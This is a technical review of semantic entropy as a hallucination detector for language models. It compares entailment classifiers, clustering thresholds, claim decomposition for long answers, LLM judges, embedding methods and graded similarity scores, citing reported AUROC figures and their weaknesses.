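In the *Nature* paper, semantic entropy's average AUROC of 0.790 covers six models and 400 test questions from each of five datasets, answered without source passages. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687. Semantic entropy's AUROC was similar for all three model families, between 0.78 and 0.81.

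In *OpenHalDet*, by contrast, entropy over word sequences beat semantic entropy for all four of the newer models in the main comparison, by about 4 to 6 percentage points on question answering and 7 to 25 on maths. The benchmark used five samples instead of ten, and a different entailment model. Fewer samples probably can't explain the whole gap, because in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* the AUROC on GSM8K was almost the same with five samples (0.865) as with ten (0.862). It did fall to 0.791 with three.

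A likelier cause of the maths results is the text the entailment model compared. The benchmark requires step-by-step reasoning in maths answers, so it may have received whole worked solutions. The routing study extracted the final answer first and reached 0.871 on GSM8K, one of the benchmark's two maths datasets. The studies used different language models, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

No AUROC in the benchmark's main table is below 50%, although dozens are between 50% and 52%. Weak detectors should sometimes land slightly below chance, so the benchmark may have reversed the scores of those that did.

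Mittal and Mittal's two results for semantic entropy are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion, although they look very different. The grader accepted only 12 of 200 answers from Llama and 5 of 200 from Qwen. The 95% confidence interval for Llama's result runs from 0.499 to 0.859.

### From trivia to medicine

Phillips and colleagues used DeBERTa and ten samples throughout, so their results show more clearly how the usual method's performance varies by subject. Averaged over four small models, AUROC fell from 0.826 on TriviaQA to 0.760 on BioASQ and 0.702 on MedicalQA, a set of medical exam questions converted from multiple choice. We might expect a fall like this if DeBERTa had trouble with medical terms.

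However, Phillips and colleagues also tested a detector that doesn't use clusters, and its AUROC fell slightly more than semantic entropy's, from 0.801 on TriviaQA to 0.659 on MedicalQA. This detector was a simple classifier trained to predict from the language model's internal state whether its answer would be correct. The models got only 17–23% of the medical questions right, and errors may simply be harder to detect when a model has learned so little about the subject.

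The fall for semantic entropy was also uneven, at 0.196 for both Llama and Qwen but only 0.051 for Gemma and Ministral. The same DeBERTa model compared the answers in each case, so an explanation based on medical vocabulary would also have to explain why Llama's and Qwen's answers were so much harder to compare. Part of the difference could be chance, because each dataset had only 150 test questions and no model gave more than about 35 correct medical answers.

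### Wrong answers that never vary

A wrong answer that the model gives in all ten samples scores 0 however good the entailment model is. Such an answer can at best tie with a right one, and AUROC counts a tie as half. If a share $u$ of the wrong answers is fully consistent, then even perfect clusters can't produce an AUROC above

$$1-\frac{u}{2}.$$

Perfect clusters would give an AUROC of 0.790 if 42% of wrong answers were fully consistent and all the others had higher uncertainty scores than every right answer. Poor clusters could give the same AUROC with far fewer consistent wrong answers. We can't tell from the benchmark result alone which case is closer to the truth.

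Consistent errors seem to be common. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked separately at questions whose samples all fell into one cluster, where semantic entropy is always 0 and AUROC is 0.5. They report that nearly half of these answers were wrong in some datasets. Their precision figures imply error rates for Qwen3-8B of about 44% on CSQA, a Chinese question-answering dataset, and 25% on TriviaQA. For Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, the rates were about 23% and 14%.

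A single cluster doesn't guarantee that the samples agreed. A false merge of several different wrong answers also produces an entropy of 0, so it looks the same in the statistics as a confident error. Someone has to read the samples to tell which happened. If they all name the same wrong city, no clustering method could have caught the error, but if they name different cities, a better entailment model would have.

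Consistent errors can also make a detector with a good AUROC unsuitable for uses that require a low error rate. In Phillips and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.811 for Ministral's answers on BioASQ, but no threshold brought the error rate below 15% while still letting the model answer a worthwhile share of the questions. Lowering the threshold doesn't help once the remaining errors all score 0.

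Samples from a different model can expose some of these errors, because another model is less likely to repeat the same mistake. Chejarla tested this with eight models and 6,000 questions from six datasets. Replacing some of a model's samples with samples from another family raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by 1.7 to 4.0 points, while going from five samples to ten from the same model raised it by only 0.5 points. Both comparisons used the models' stated confidence as a tie-breaker. The strictest rule in that study accepted an answer only if the model repeated it under a different prompt and a second model agreed, but it still let through 16% of the errors.

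### Changing only the comparison

Chejarla tested how much the entailment model matters by keeping the samples and correctness labels the same and changing only how the program compared answers. The test used short answers to TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches. One version counted two answers as equivalent only if they were identical, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. Replacing that rule with entailment clustering lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points, and in an audit of 200 merges, 8% were clearly wrong.

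A plausible explanation is that short answers with the same meaning are often identical strings, such as "Paris" and "Paris", so the exact rule makes few false splits, while the entailment model adds false merges. With full sentences, the exact rule would separate nearly everything, and we would expect entailment to do much better. Still, the test shows that an entailment model doesn't necessarily improve on string matching.

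Replacing the comparison model can also help. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to judge whether two answers give the same fact, then substituted it for the usual comparison in several uncertainty methods without changing the rest of each method. Detection improved in 120 of 126 tests. The best combination had an average AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest method with a standard comparison.

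That result shows that the comparison matters for detection, but not that the new clusters are closer to human judgement. The training examples taught the encoder to put correct answers close together and separate them from incorrect ones, but not to group two phrasings of the same *wrong* answer. An encoder that scattered wrong answers too widely would make more false splits, which could raise its AUROC.

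The threshold for calling two answers equivalent can matter as much as the choice of model. Hoche and colleagues' encoder had an AUROC of 0.656 with a threshold of 0.3 and 0.751 with a threshold of 0.7. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports 0.78 for a strict setting that separated answers with minor differences in wording, and 0.83 for a looser one. In *SINdex* (2025), a very strict threshold also lowered AUROC on TriviaQA, and changing only the clustering algorithm gave results of 0.796, 0.726 and 0.814. These differences are about as large as semantic entropy's advantage over ordinary entropy in the *Nature* paper.

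These experiments all varied thresholds for similarity scores, so they don't show how sensitive DeBERTa's entailment test is to its threshold. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* used DeBERTa with a threshold of 0.5 and lists testing other thresholds as future work.

The same paper did find that DeBERTa was sensitive to the form of its input. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model answered "Canberra" in almost all of its samples but added different invented details each time. Pairs of these answers failed the entailment test, so the entropy reached its maximum despite the agreement on the city. The researchers fixed this by extracting the short answer before clustering.

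They also found that putting the question before each answer, with the labels "Question" and "Answer", made DeBERTa less likely to report entailment, even for nearly identical answers. They removed the question by default, contrary to the standard recipe. Their notes describe the effect on entropy rather than AUROC, but suggest that anyone using DeBERTa should test both formats.

Truncation can also change the clusters. In some of its experiments, *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* limits each pair of answers to 100 tokens in total and cuts the longer answer first. If two answers differ only after the cut, the classifier receives identical texts and will almost certainly merge them.

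Researchers often choose these settings based on detection results. Farquhar and colleagues picked DeBERTa for their biographies because it gave the highest AUROC on the training data. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) clusters embeddings instead of using an entailment model. For each pairing of a language model and a dataset, it tries 450 combinations of two clustering settings and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on held-out questions.

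This kind of tuning makes sense if the only goal is to detect errors on similar questions, though it requires questions with known answers. But it selects whatever grouping best separates right answers from wrong ones. If splitting paraphrases helps on one dataset, tuning will favor settings that split them, and those settings could cause false alarms on a different dataset or with a new language model.

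## What goes wrong with long answers?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from answers of a sentence or less. People often ask language models for a paragraph or more, and at that length the two-way entailment test can fail even if the classifier gets every label right.

### One difference separates two paragraphs

A text entails a paragraph only if it entails every claim in the paragraph. Suppose a model writes four short biographies of the same (invented) chemist, each with three claims:

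| Sample | Profession | Birthplace | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemist | Leeds | 1961 |
| 2 | Chemist | Leeds | 1964 |
| 3 | Chemist | Leeds | 1967 |
| 4 | Chemist | Leeds | 1970 |

The four samples agree on two of the three claims, but the years conflict, so no sample entails another and each gets its own cluster. Discrete semantic entropy is log 4, or 1.39, the maximum for four samples. Four biographies that disagreed about everything would get the same score. If we score each column separately, the entropies are 0, 0 and 1.39, which average 0.46 and show that only the year is in doubt.

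*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) scores whole stories in a similar way. A language model labels each story's main character, location, genre and five other attributes. The score is the entropy of each attribute's labels, averaged over the eight attributes. The paper uses it to measure how varied a model's stories are, not to find errors. The method needs a list of attributes that every text has, so it suits stories and perhaps biographies, but not answers to arbitrary questions.

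The problem gets worse as answers get longer. Suppose a paragraph states ten facts, and the model gives its usual version of each fact 90% of the time, independently of the others. Only 35% of samples will have the usual version of all ten. If three of ten samples match and each of the other seven differs from all the rest, the entropy is 1.97 out of a maximum of 2.30. A typical nine-to-one split on a single fact gives only 0.325.

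Samples can also end up in different clusters without disagreeing about anything. Suppose each biography a model generates includes five facts chosen at random from the same eight. There are 56 possible selections, so on average only one pair of biographies in 56 will contain the same five facts. In every other pair, each text includes something the other lacks, so neither entails the other. The non-defeating rule doesn't help, because it requires entailment in at least one direction.

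Even one-sentence answers can have this problem if they contain lists. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) prints ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to the question of which organs lupus mostly affects. All ten name the skin and kidneys, and eight name the joints, but some add the heart, the brain or the lymph nodes. The answers contain seven different sets of organs, so a perfect classifier with the strict rule would give an entropy of 1.83, even though the model's main answer was correct. The non-defeating rule would help here by lowering the entropy to 0.64, because the first answer names only the skin, joints and kidneys, and most of the longer lists entail it.

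When nearly every answer has its own cluster, discrete semantic entropy is nearly the same for every question and can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The probability-weighted version still varies, but only because it reduces to entropy over word sequences, which semantic entropy was supposed to improve on. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) describes both effects and reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and the number of clusters on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

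That correlation doesn't prove that length causes false splits. A model may give longer answers when it is uncertain, and those answers would also differ more in meaning. But the answers in that study averaged only 4.1 words across five datasets, so the number of clusters seems to grow with length well before answers reach a paragraph.

### Classifiers trained on sentences

Longer texts also make wrong labels more likely. MNLI and SNLI mostly pair one sentence with another, so they give a classifier few training examples that require combining evidence from several sentences or working out whom "she" refers to. Two paragraphs about the same subject share many words, which could trigger the overlap shortcut and cause the classifier to miss a real difference. Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) point out in *SelfCheck-Eval* that two maths solutions can share most of their reasoning and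 differ only in the final step, or look very different and reach the same answer.

In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) tested several entailment models on text longer than a trivia answer. They used semantic entropy to measure how many different ideas a model considers when solving practical puzzles with everyday objects. They computed it for each step of a solution instead of the whole, which avoids comparing long texts. To choose an entailment model, they had three people judge 55 pairs of steps. By majority vote, 26 pairs showed entailment and 29 didn't.

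| Entailment model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base, trained for longer NLI texts | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, MNLI version | 67.3% |
| BART-large, MNLI version | 52.7% |
| Another DeBERTa-v3-large | 52.7% |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI version | 47.2% |

Two of the classifiers scored 52.7%, the same as answering "no entailment" every time. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether they did this, but if they did, they would put every step in its own cluster. The best result came from a smaller DeBERTa trained for longer texts, which suggests that suitable training can matter more than size. However, it beat GPT-4o by only three pairs, and the human raters agreed only moderately, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.61 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

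Input limits cause further errors. Classifiers like these usually accept about 512 tokens for both texts together, and the software cuts off the rest. Muhammed and colleagues report that RoBERTa-large failed on long maths solutions for this reason. Besides causing false merges, a cut can make a claim look unsupported by removing the sentence that confirms it, such as the last sentence of a sample.

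### Comparing smaller pieces

Researchers who check summaries faced the same difficulty earlier. A summary is faithful if its source entails it, but the source may be a long article. Laban and colleagues (2022), in *SummaC*, split the article and the summary into sentences, ran an NLI classifier on sentence pairs and combined the results. Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-Pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, also applied sentence-level classifiers to longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues cite *SummaC* for the finding that entailment measures factuality better when applied at the right granularity.

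Checking a summary is in one respect easier than clustering samples, because the source is a fixed reference and entailment has to hold in only one direction. Sampled paragraphs have no fixed reference, and each may cover different facts in a different order.

### The biography experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on paragraphs using a dataset called FactualBio. They chose 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and had GPT-4 write a biography of each. The biographies averaged 442 characters, or roughly 110 to 150 tokens, so two would easily have fit in DeBERTa's input. GPT-4 then broke the biographies into 150 claims, which the researchers checked by hand, finding 45 false.

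The obvious method would be to regenerate each sentence several times and cluster the results. Farquhar and colleagues rejected this because the new sentence might describe the person's family one time and their profession the next. The model would look unsure of the facts when it was only varying what to mention. Their procedure fixes the topic first:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the paragraph, each as a separate sentence. This step is called claim decomposition.
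2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The program clusters the three new answers together with the original claim and computes discrete semantic entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

Each claim therefore needs 18 new answers, or 2,700 for the whole dataset. With four texts per question, the entropy can only be 0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 or 1.39. If all four texts match and DeBERTa wrongly splits one off, the question's score rises by 0.56 but the claim's average rises by only 0.09. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of occasional mistakes. But if DeBERTa makes the same mistake for every question, for example by failing to match the full-sentence claim with one-word answers, the claim's average rises by the full 0.56.

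Farquhar and colleagues chose DeBERTa here because it gave the best detection on their training data. This didn't surprise them, since the claims and the new answers are both short. They paired it with the non-defeating rule, which suits this comparison because a claim often contains more information than the answer to a single question. If the claim is that someone was president from 2016 to 2020 and the question is when the presidency began, the claim entails the answer "2016", but "2016" doesn't entail the whole claim.

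The experiment is evidence that DeBERTa can work after a language model has reduced a paragraph to short statements, but not that it can compare whole paragraphs. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, with or without first showing it the regenerated answers. Semantic entropy also gave the best accuracy on the remaining claims until a fifth had been rejected, after which GPT-4 with the regenerated answers was slightly more accurate.

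With only 45 false claims, these comparisons are imprecise. An AUROC of 0.75, for example, would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.09, or more if errors within a biography are related. The main comparison also leaves out clustering of whole paragraphs, so it doesn't measure how much the decomposition helped.

### Why the questions cause most of the errors

Farquhar and colleagues agreed with every decomposition in their dataset and identified question generation as the main source of error. The questions don't always target the claim well, and sometimes they miss an obvious part of it. To cover more of the claim, the researchers ran the question-writing prompt twice, generating three questions each time.

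A question that is too broad can make a true claim look doubtful. Suppose the claim is that Danny Faure was president of Seychelles, and the question is which government post he held. He had earlier been vice president and minister of finance. If GPT-4 gives all three posts as separate answers, each is correct, but they differ in meaning and only "president" matches the claim, so the entropy is 1.04. A better entailment model wouldn't fix this, because the labels are already correct.

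A question that is too narrow can have the opposite effect. In a biography of Faure, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that he became the African Union's special envoy on maritime security, a post that doesn't exist. Asking which African Union post he took would presuppose that he took one, and a model might give the same invented title each time. To prevent this, the question-writing prompt includes an instruction not to use specific facts from the claim.

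The answering prompt includes the biography up to that point, which helps the model understand the question but also exposes it to any earlier false claims. If the biography has already given the wrong profession, the model may consistently invent awards to match it.

### Comparing a claim with a whole sample

Other methods avoid writing questions by breaking up only one of the two texts. SelfCheckGPT (2023) samples several complete passages and checks each sentence of the original passage against every sample. Its NLI version runs a classifier with the sample as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis, then averages the resulting probabilities. It doesn't form clusters, so the order of the samples doesn't matter.

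LUQ (2024) also scores sentences individually and then combines the scores. Nguyen and colleagues note that LUQ relies on similarities from an NLI model and so inherits that model's weaknesses. Their method, based on pairwise similarity, outperformed a version of LUQ on one-sentence outputs, but they leave paragraphs to future work.

Muhammed and colleagues compared the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT with prompted language models on two datasets. WikiBio has 238 generated passages of about eight sentences each, and the program scored each sentence separately. AIME Math has 998 GPT-4o solutions to competition problems, which the program scored whole because they are hard to divide. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100 for a perfect ordering and equals the percentage of items in the target class for a random one.

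| Method | WikiBio: finding false sentences | WikiBio: finding true sentences | AIME: finding wrong solutions | AIME: finding right solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ordering | 67–73 | 27–33 | 86 | 14 |
| Word frequencies | 85.6 | 58.5 | 85.7 | 14.9 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 92.5 | 66.1 | 87.6 | 17.5 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 93.4 | 67.1 | 95.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 94.0 | 74.1 | 93.9 | 24.3 |

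The random scores for WikiBio are ranges because the paper's text and table give different figures for how many sentences were accurate. DeBERTa did almost as well as GPT-3.5 on that dataset, but was barely better than random on whole maths solutions. Most of the apparent success in detecting wrong solutions comes from 86% of the solutions being wrong, though Muhammed and colleagues describe the detection as robust across methods.

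The drop from WikiBio to AIME doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the subject changed too. MNLI contains no competition mathematics, and GPT-4o also did badly at finding correct solutions.

Zhao and colleagues tested this more directly. They had GPT-5-mini break a long answer into claims, sampled ten more answers to the same prompt, and used an entailment model to check whether each sample supported each claim. Their uncertainty score, SeSE, is low for claims that many samples support. They then compared entailment models on paragraphs Gemini-3-Flash wrote about obscure subjects, keeping everything else the same. DeBERTa did poorly, while GPT-5-mini did about as well as the larger GPT-5.

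This result seems to conflict with DeBERTa's success on WikiBio, where it also compared a long premise with a short hypothesis, but several differences could explain the conflict. SelfCheckGPT averages probabilities, which can rank sentences usefully even when the classifier's yes-or-no decisions are poor, whereas SeSE uses only those decisions. Most WikiBio sentences were false, compared with about a quarter of Gemini's claims, and a newer model's errors may be harder to spot. The safest conclusion is that a good result for DeBERTa on older passages doesn't carry over to current models.

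Zhao and colleagues tested 7,407 claims from Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, using GPT-5-mini as the judge. SeSE had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, and a version of discrete semantic entropy adapted to long answers had 0.78 to 0.85. SelfCheckGPT had only 0.61 to 0.65 with the same judge. Good results therefore depend on how a method combines the judgements as well as on the entailment model.

### When the samples don't mention the claim

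One such choice is how to treat a sample that neither supports nor contradicts a claim. For each claim, Chakrabarti sorted 25 samples by DeBERTa's label, which gives at most three clusters, and computed the entropy of the cluster sizes. If half the samples support the claim and half contradict it, the entropy is about 0.69. But the entropy is 0 if all 25 are neutral because none mentions the claim, or if all 25 contradict it. Zero entropy looks like certainty in both cases, although a detector should flag a claim that no other sample supports.

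This could partly explain the earlier finding that semantic entropy is lower on false claims that follow other false claims. The 25 samples were fresh answers to the original prompt, so they would often omit the first false claim and any further details about it. Those samples would be neutral towards the follow-up claim, and the entropy would be low even if the model wasn't confident about that claim. Counting how many samples were neutral for each claim would test this explanation.

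Measuring support avoids the problem but can lead to the opposite mistake. If a true but minor fact appears in only one of ten sampled biographies, the other nine don't support it and the fact looks doubtful. Farquhar and colleagues instead ask a question about the fact, so every sample has to address it.

### Does decomposition solve the problem?

Decomposition solves the problem of whole paragraphs failing to entail each other, since one wrong date no longer affects the score for a correct birthplace, but it still requires entailment judgements. If a method breaks up both sides, the comparisons are short enough for DeBERTa, but the method needs good questions. If it breaks up only one side, it needs no questions, but the entailment model has to check a short claim against a long text, which DeBERTa did poorly in Zhao and colleagues' test.

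The splitting step can also introduce errors. The biography of Faure comes from an example that Zhao and colleagues print in full. DeepSeek correctly wrote that he had been minister of finance, but in one of the 13 extracted claims he is minister of the environment. The annotation marks this claim as false and gives "Minister of Finance" as the correction, so an error from the splitting step is counted against DeepSeek.

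A mistake like this can make a detector look better than it is. Other samples would probably name the finance ministry, so they wouldn't support the extracted claim. Its uncertainty score would then be high, and the evaluation would count the claim as a successfully detected hallucination. One example doesn't show how often this happens, and Farquhar and colleagues found no such errors among their 150 claims.

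Splitting can also change what a claim means by removing its context. DeepSeek wrote that Faure focused on economic reforms during his presidency. The annotators marked this false because Wikipedia clearly records the reforms only from his time as finance minister. If the splitting step had dropped "during his presidency", the claim would have been true. Zhao and colleagues use a prompt that requires each claim to be complete on its own. This reduces the risk, but the longer claims give the entailment model more details to match.

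A program could catch many of these errors by checking every extracted claim against the original paragraph before scoring it. But that check is itself an entailment judgement with a long premise and a short hypothesis, so it would need a better model than DeBERTa.

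## Do language-model judges, embeddings or graded scores work better?

Semantic entropy uses the entailment model only to decide which answers mean the same thing and so belong in one cluster. An LLM judge can replace the entailment model, as can a measure of how close the answers' embeddings are. A third option is to keep the entailment model but skip the clustering, and compute uncertainty directly from how strongly each pair of answers matches.

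### LLM judges

Farquhar and colleagues' prompt for GPT-3.5, described earlier, uses the same three labels as DeBERTa, so the clustering algorithm doesn't change. A language model has more world knowledge than a small classifier, so it should be better at recognising different names for the same disease. But the answers are still grouped by entailment, which is why GPT-3.5 separated the two BSkyB answers. It might have kept them together if prompted to judge whether they would count as the same reply to the question.

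With ten answers per question, grouping the answers to 400 questions this way takes between 7,200 calls to the judge (if all the answers to each question match) and 36,000 (if none do). Asking the judge to group all ten answers at once takes only one call per question, but it has to compare them all in that call.

Results also depend on which judge is available. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* used GPT-4o-mini to test LLM judging because OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5. A threshold chosen with one judge may not suit its replacement, so users of a commercial model may have to recalibrate when the provider withdraws it. For its main experiments, the paper used DeBERTa, which matched the human labels about as well and cost less.

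Much of the published evidence, including some in recent papers, comes from judges that are now old. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, used Qwen2.5 models from 2024 to judge lists of five answers about an image. Each list's score was the number of answers that agreed. Two people scored 100 of the lists and settled their differences by discussion. The judges matched the people's scores exactly on 66 lists and came within one point on 91. The average error was 0.49 points, so the other nine scores were off by about 2.7 points on average. An error that large can make four matching answers out of five look like one or two.

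A newer judge, GPT-5-mini, did much better than DeBERTa in the long-answer test described in the previous section. That task is harder than matching short answers, so its advantage may be smaller on trivia questions.

Using the same model to write and judge the answers, as in the radiology study described earlier, adds a risk. A model that can't distinguish two diagnoses may give both across its answers and then judge them equivalent. The same gap in knowledge would then cause both the error and the low entropy, and false merges would be most common on the questions the method is supposed to flag.

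The human-labelled POTATO dataset doesn't show such a problem, although GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers. But the answers are things like the names of continents, and a model that can name the continents can also tell them apart. A better test would use questions the model gets wrong, and compare its groupings with another model's and a person's.

### Embeddings

An embedding model reads each answer separately and turns it into a vector, so ten answers need ten runs. The program then compares the vectors by simple arithmetic, usually cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. *SINdex* reports that, with 200 answers per question, this made its method 60 times faster than earlier ones.

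*SINdex* puts the question in front of each answer, embeds the combined text, and groups answers whose average cosine similarity is at least 0.95. The paper's text describes starting with every answer in its own cluster and repeatedly merging the two closest clusters. The pseudocode is simpler. It takes the answers one at a time and adds each to the first cluster that is close enough, so the order of the answers can still affect the result.

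The score is a modified entropy. If cluster $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the answers and an average internal similarity $\bar c_i$, then

$$\text{SINdex} = -\sum_i p_i'\log p_i', \qquad p_i' = p_i\,\bar c_i.$$

The factor $\bar c_i$ is meant to raise the uncertainty when a cluster is loose. It can also lower the score below the ordinary entropy, which the paper argues is impossible. When all the answers are in one cluster, an average similarity of 0.96 raises the score from 0 to 0.04. But $-p\log p$ is largest at a share of about 37%, so shrinking a share that is already below 37% lowers the score. Five clusters of two answers each, all with a similarity of 0.96, score 1.58 instead of 1.61. The adjustment is small in both cases because the clustering only accepts close matches, so most of the difference from semantic entropy must come from the clusters.

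The paper illustrates those clusters with six answers to the question of which planet is third from the sun. Three are Earth, two are Saturn and one is Mars, in varied wording such as "It is not Earth, it's Saturn". The embeddings produced the three correct groups, with an entropy of 1.01, while the entailment test produced five groups, with an entropy of 1.56.

Across four language models and four datasets, the method had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in all 16 comparisons, by 0.057 on average. However, *SINdex* used the same embedding model to cluster answers and to decide which were correct, counting an answer as correct only if its cosine similarity to the reference was above 0.95. If a wordy but correct answer falls short of that threshold, the evaluation marks it wrong, and the clustering is likely to put similar answers in different clusters and give them a high uncertainty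 score, which raises the method's AUROC. DeBERTa's mistakes are less likely to coincide with labelling errors, so the comparison favours the new method by an unknown amount.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* uses a more elaborate clustering step:

1. The program picks $K$ of the answers as centres, or medoids, and assigns every other answer to the nearest one. It then adjusts the medoids to make the clusters tighter.
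2. It repeats this for different values of $K$, starting at two.
3. It rejects any grouping that contains a cluster whose answers are too far from their medoid on average.
4. Among the remaining groupings, it looks for compact clusters that are far apart, and stops adding clusters when the improvement becomes small.

Each medoid is a real answer, so a person checking the output can see what each cluster is about. But the search starts at two clusters, so the method can put all the answers in one cluster only if their embeddings are practically identical. As described, it will wrongly split almost any set of equivalent answers whose wording varies, such as nine samples of "Paris" and one of "It's Paris". This may do little harm on short answers, which a model often repeats word for word when it can answer the question.

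The method had a slightly higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 16 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The average gain was only 0.005 and the largest was 0.023, and the paper reports an uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.04 for each figure. The method also used thresholds tuned separately for each combination. These results suggest that embeddings can replace DeBERTa on short answers with little loss, but not that they detect errors better.

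### When one letter changes the answer

The two answers in the sotorasib example, "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D", differ by one letter but refer to different mutations. Their embeddings are likely to be close because both names refer to variants of the same protein and appear in similar texts. When the question is placed in front of each answer, the two inputs also share nearly all their words.

Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, warn that embeddings can rate related statements as similar even when they are factually inconsistent. The general-purpose encoder that Hoche and colleagues tested did this. An entailment model can make the same mistake, but it processes both answers together and so can compare their last letters directly, whereas an embedding model compresses each answer separately.

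Changing the threshold may not help. "The G12C-mutant form of the KRAS protein" means the same as "KRAS G12C" but looks much less like it than "KRAS G12D" does. If the embedding model also gives the paraphrase a lower similarity score, every threshold that keeps the paraphrase in the cluster will also admit "KRAS G12D", which is a different mutation.

Results on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, are consistent with this weakness, since many wrong answers differ from the right one only in a digit. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues, 2026) tested an embedding-based score with six language models. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC on SVAMP for all six, by 0.025 on average, but the embedding-based score did better in 15 of the 24 comparisons on the other four datasets. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, the new method did worse than semantic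 entropy on SVAMP for three of four models, but in only one of 16 comparisons on other datasets.

These two results aren't independent, because the papers share three authors and many baseline figures. SVAMP was also the only dataset for which Sankalpana and colleagues gave the language models a context passage, so the digits may not be the whole explanation.

### Combining embeddings with entailment

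In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first group identical answers, then merge answers with a cosine similarity above 0.92, and then run a DeBERTa model on the pairs that are still separate. Finally, they reconsider the borderline cases.

Replacing ordinary clustering with this hybrid raised the AUROC of semantic entropy in all six settings. The gains were 0.016 to 0.042 when the language model had no source passage, and 0.116 and 0.173 when it had one. The two large gains are less certain because the models made few errors when they had a passage. Token-level entropy, another baseline in the same table, also looks wrong, because its AUROCs of between 0.17 and 0.32 would mean that the models were usually more confident when they were wrong.

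In this hybrid, a pair needs to pass only one of the tests. That should reduce false splits, but if the embeddings of "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" are close enough, the program merges them before DeBERTa sees them. Li and Du combine the two signals in the opposite way, by multiplying them:

$$W_{ij} = \sqrt{S^{\text{emb}}_{ij}\, S^{\text{nli}}_{ij}}.$$

A low score on either test pulls the combined score down. For example, an embedding similarity of 0.96 and a mutual entailment score of 0.04 give a combined score of 0.20. This makes false merges less likely but false splits more likely, because a paraphrase has to score high on both tests.

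### Scores without clusters

Clustering turns each comparison into a yes or a no. If the entailment probability in one direction is 0.49 and the threshold is 0.5, clustering treats the two answers as no more alike than "Paris" and "Rome". Graded scores avoid this by using the strength of every match.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun introduced one of the first in *Generating with Confidence* (2023). It treats the answers as points in a network and gives each pair a link with weight $w_{ij}$, the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions. Each answer also has a link of weight 1 to itself. Let $W$ be the matrix of weights and $D$ the diagonal matrix of their row sums. The score uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the network's normalised Laplacian:

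$$L = I - D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_i \max(0,\,1-\lambda_i).$$

Each group of answers with no links to the rest produces one eigenvalue of zero, which adds 1 to the score. The score therefore equals the number of clusters when the clusters are clean, but it can fall between whole numbers when answers are partially linked. Lin and colleagues also proposed simpler measures, and Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2024), in *CSS*, describe one that amounts to 1 minus the average similarity of all pairs.

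Kernel Language Entropy (KLE), which Nikitin, Kossen, Gal and Marttinen introduced in 2024, also starts from an entailment model. In the version that *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* describes, each direction of a pair contributes 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The weight of the link is the sum of the two, so it runs from 0 to 2. The method then computes

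$$K = e^{-tL}, \qquad L = D - W,$$

with $t = 0.3$. This matrix, called a heat kernel, describes how heat placed on one answer would spread along the links to the others in a short time. After rescaling $K$ so that its eigenvalues $\mu_i$ add up to 1, KLE takes their entropy, $-\sum_i \mu_i\log\mu_i$. If all the answers are strongly linked, one eigenvalue dominates and the entropy is low.

Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy (SNNE), from Nguyen and colleagues in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, needs no eigenvalues:

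$$\text{SNNE} = -\frac{\log S_1 + \dots + \log S_n}{n}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j} e^{f(a_i,a_j)/\tau}.$$

Here $f$ is any measure of similarity between two answers, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches dominate. The expression becomes discrete semantic entropy if $f$ is chosen so that the exponential equals $1/n$ for two answers in the same cluster and 0 otherwise, because $S_i$ is then the share of answers in the same cluster as answer $i$.

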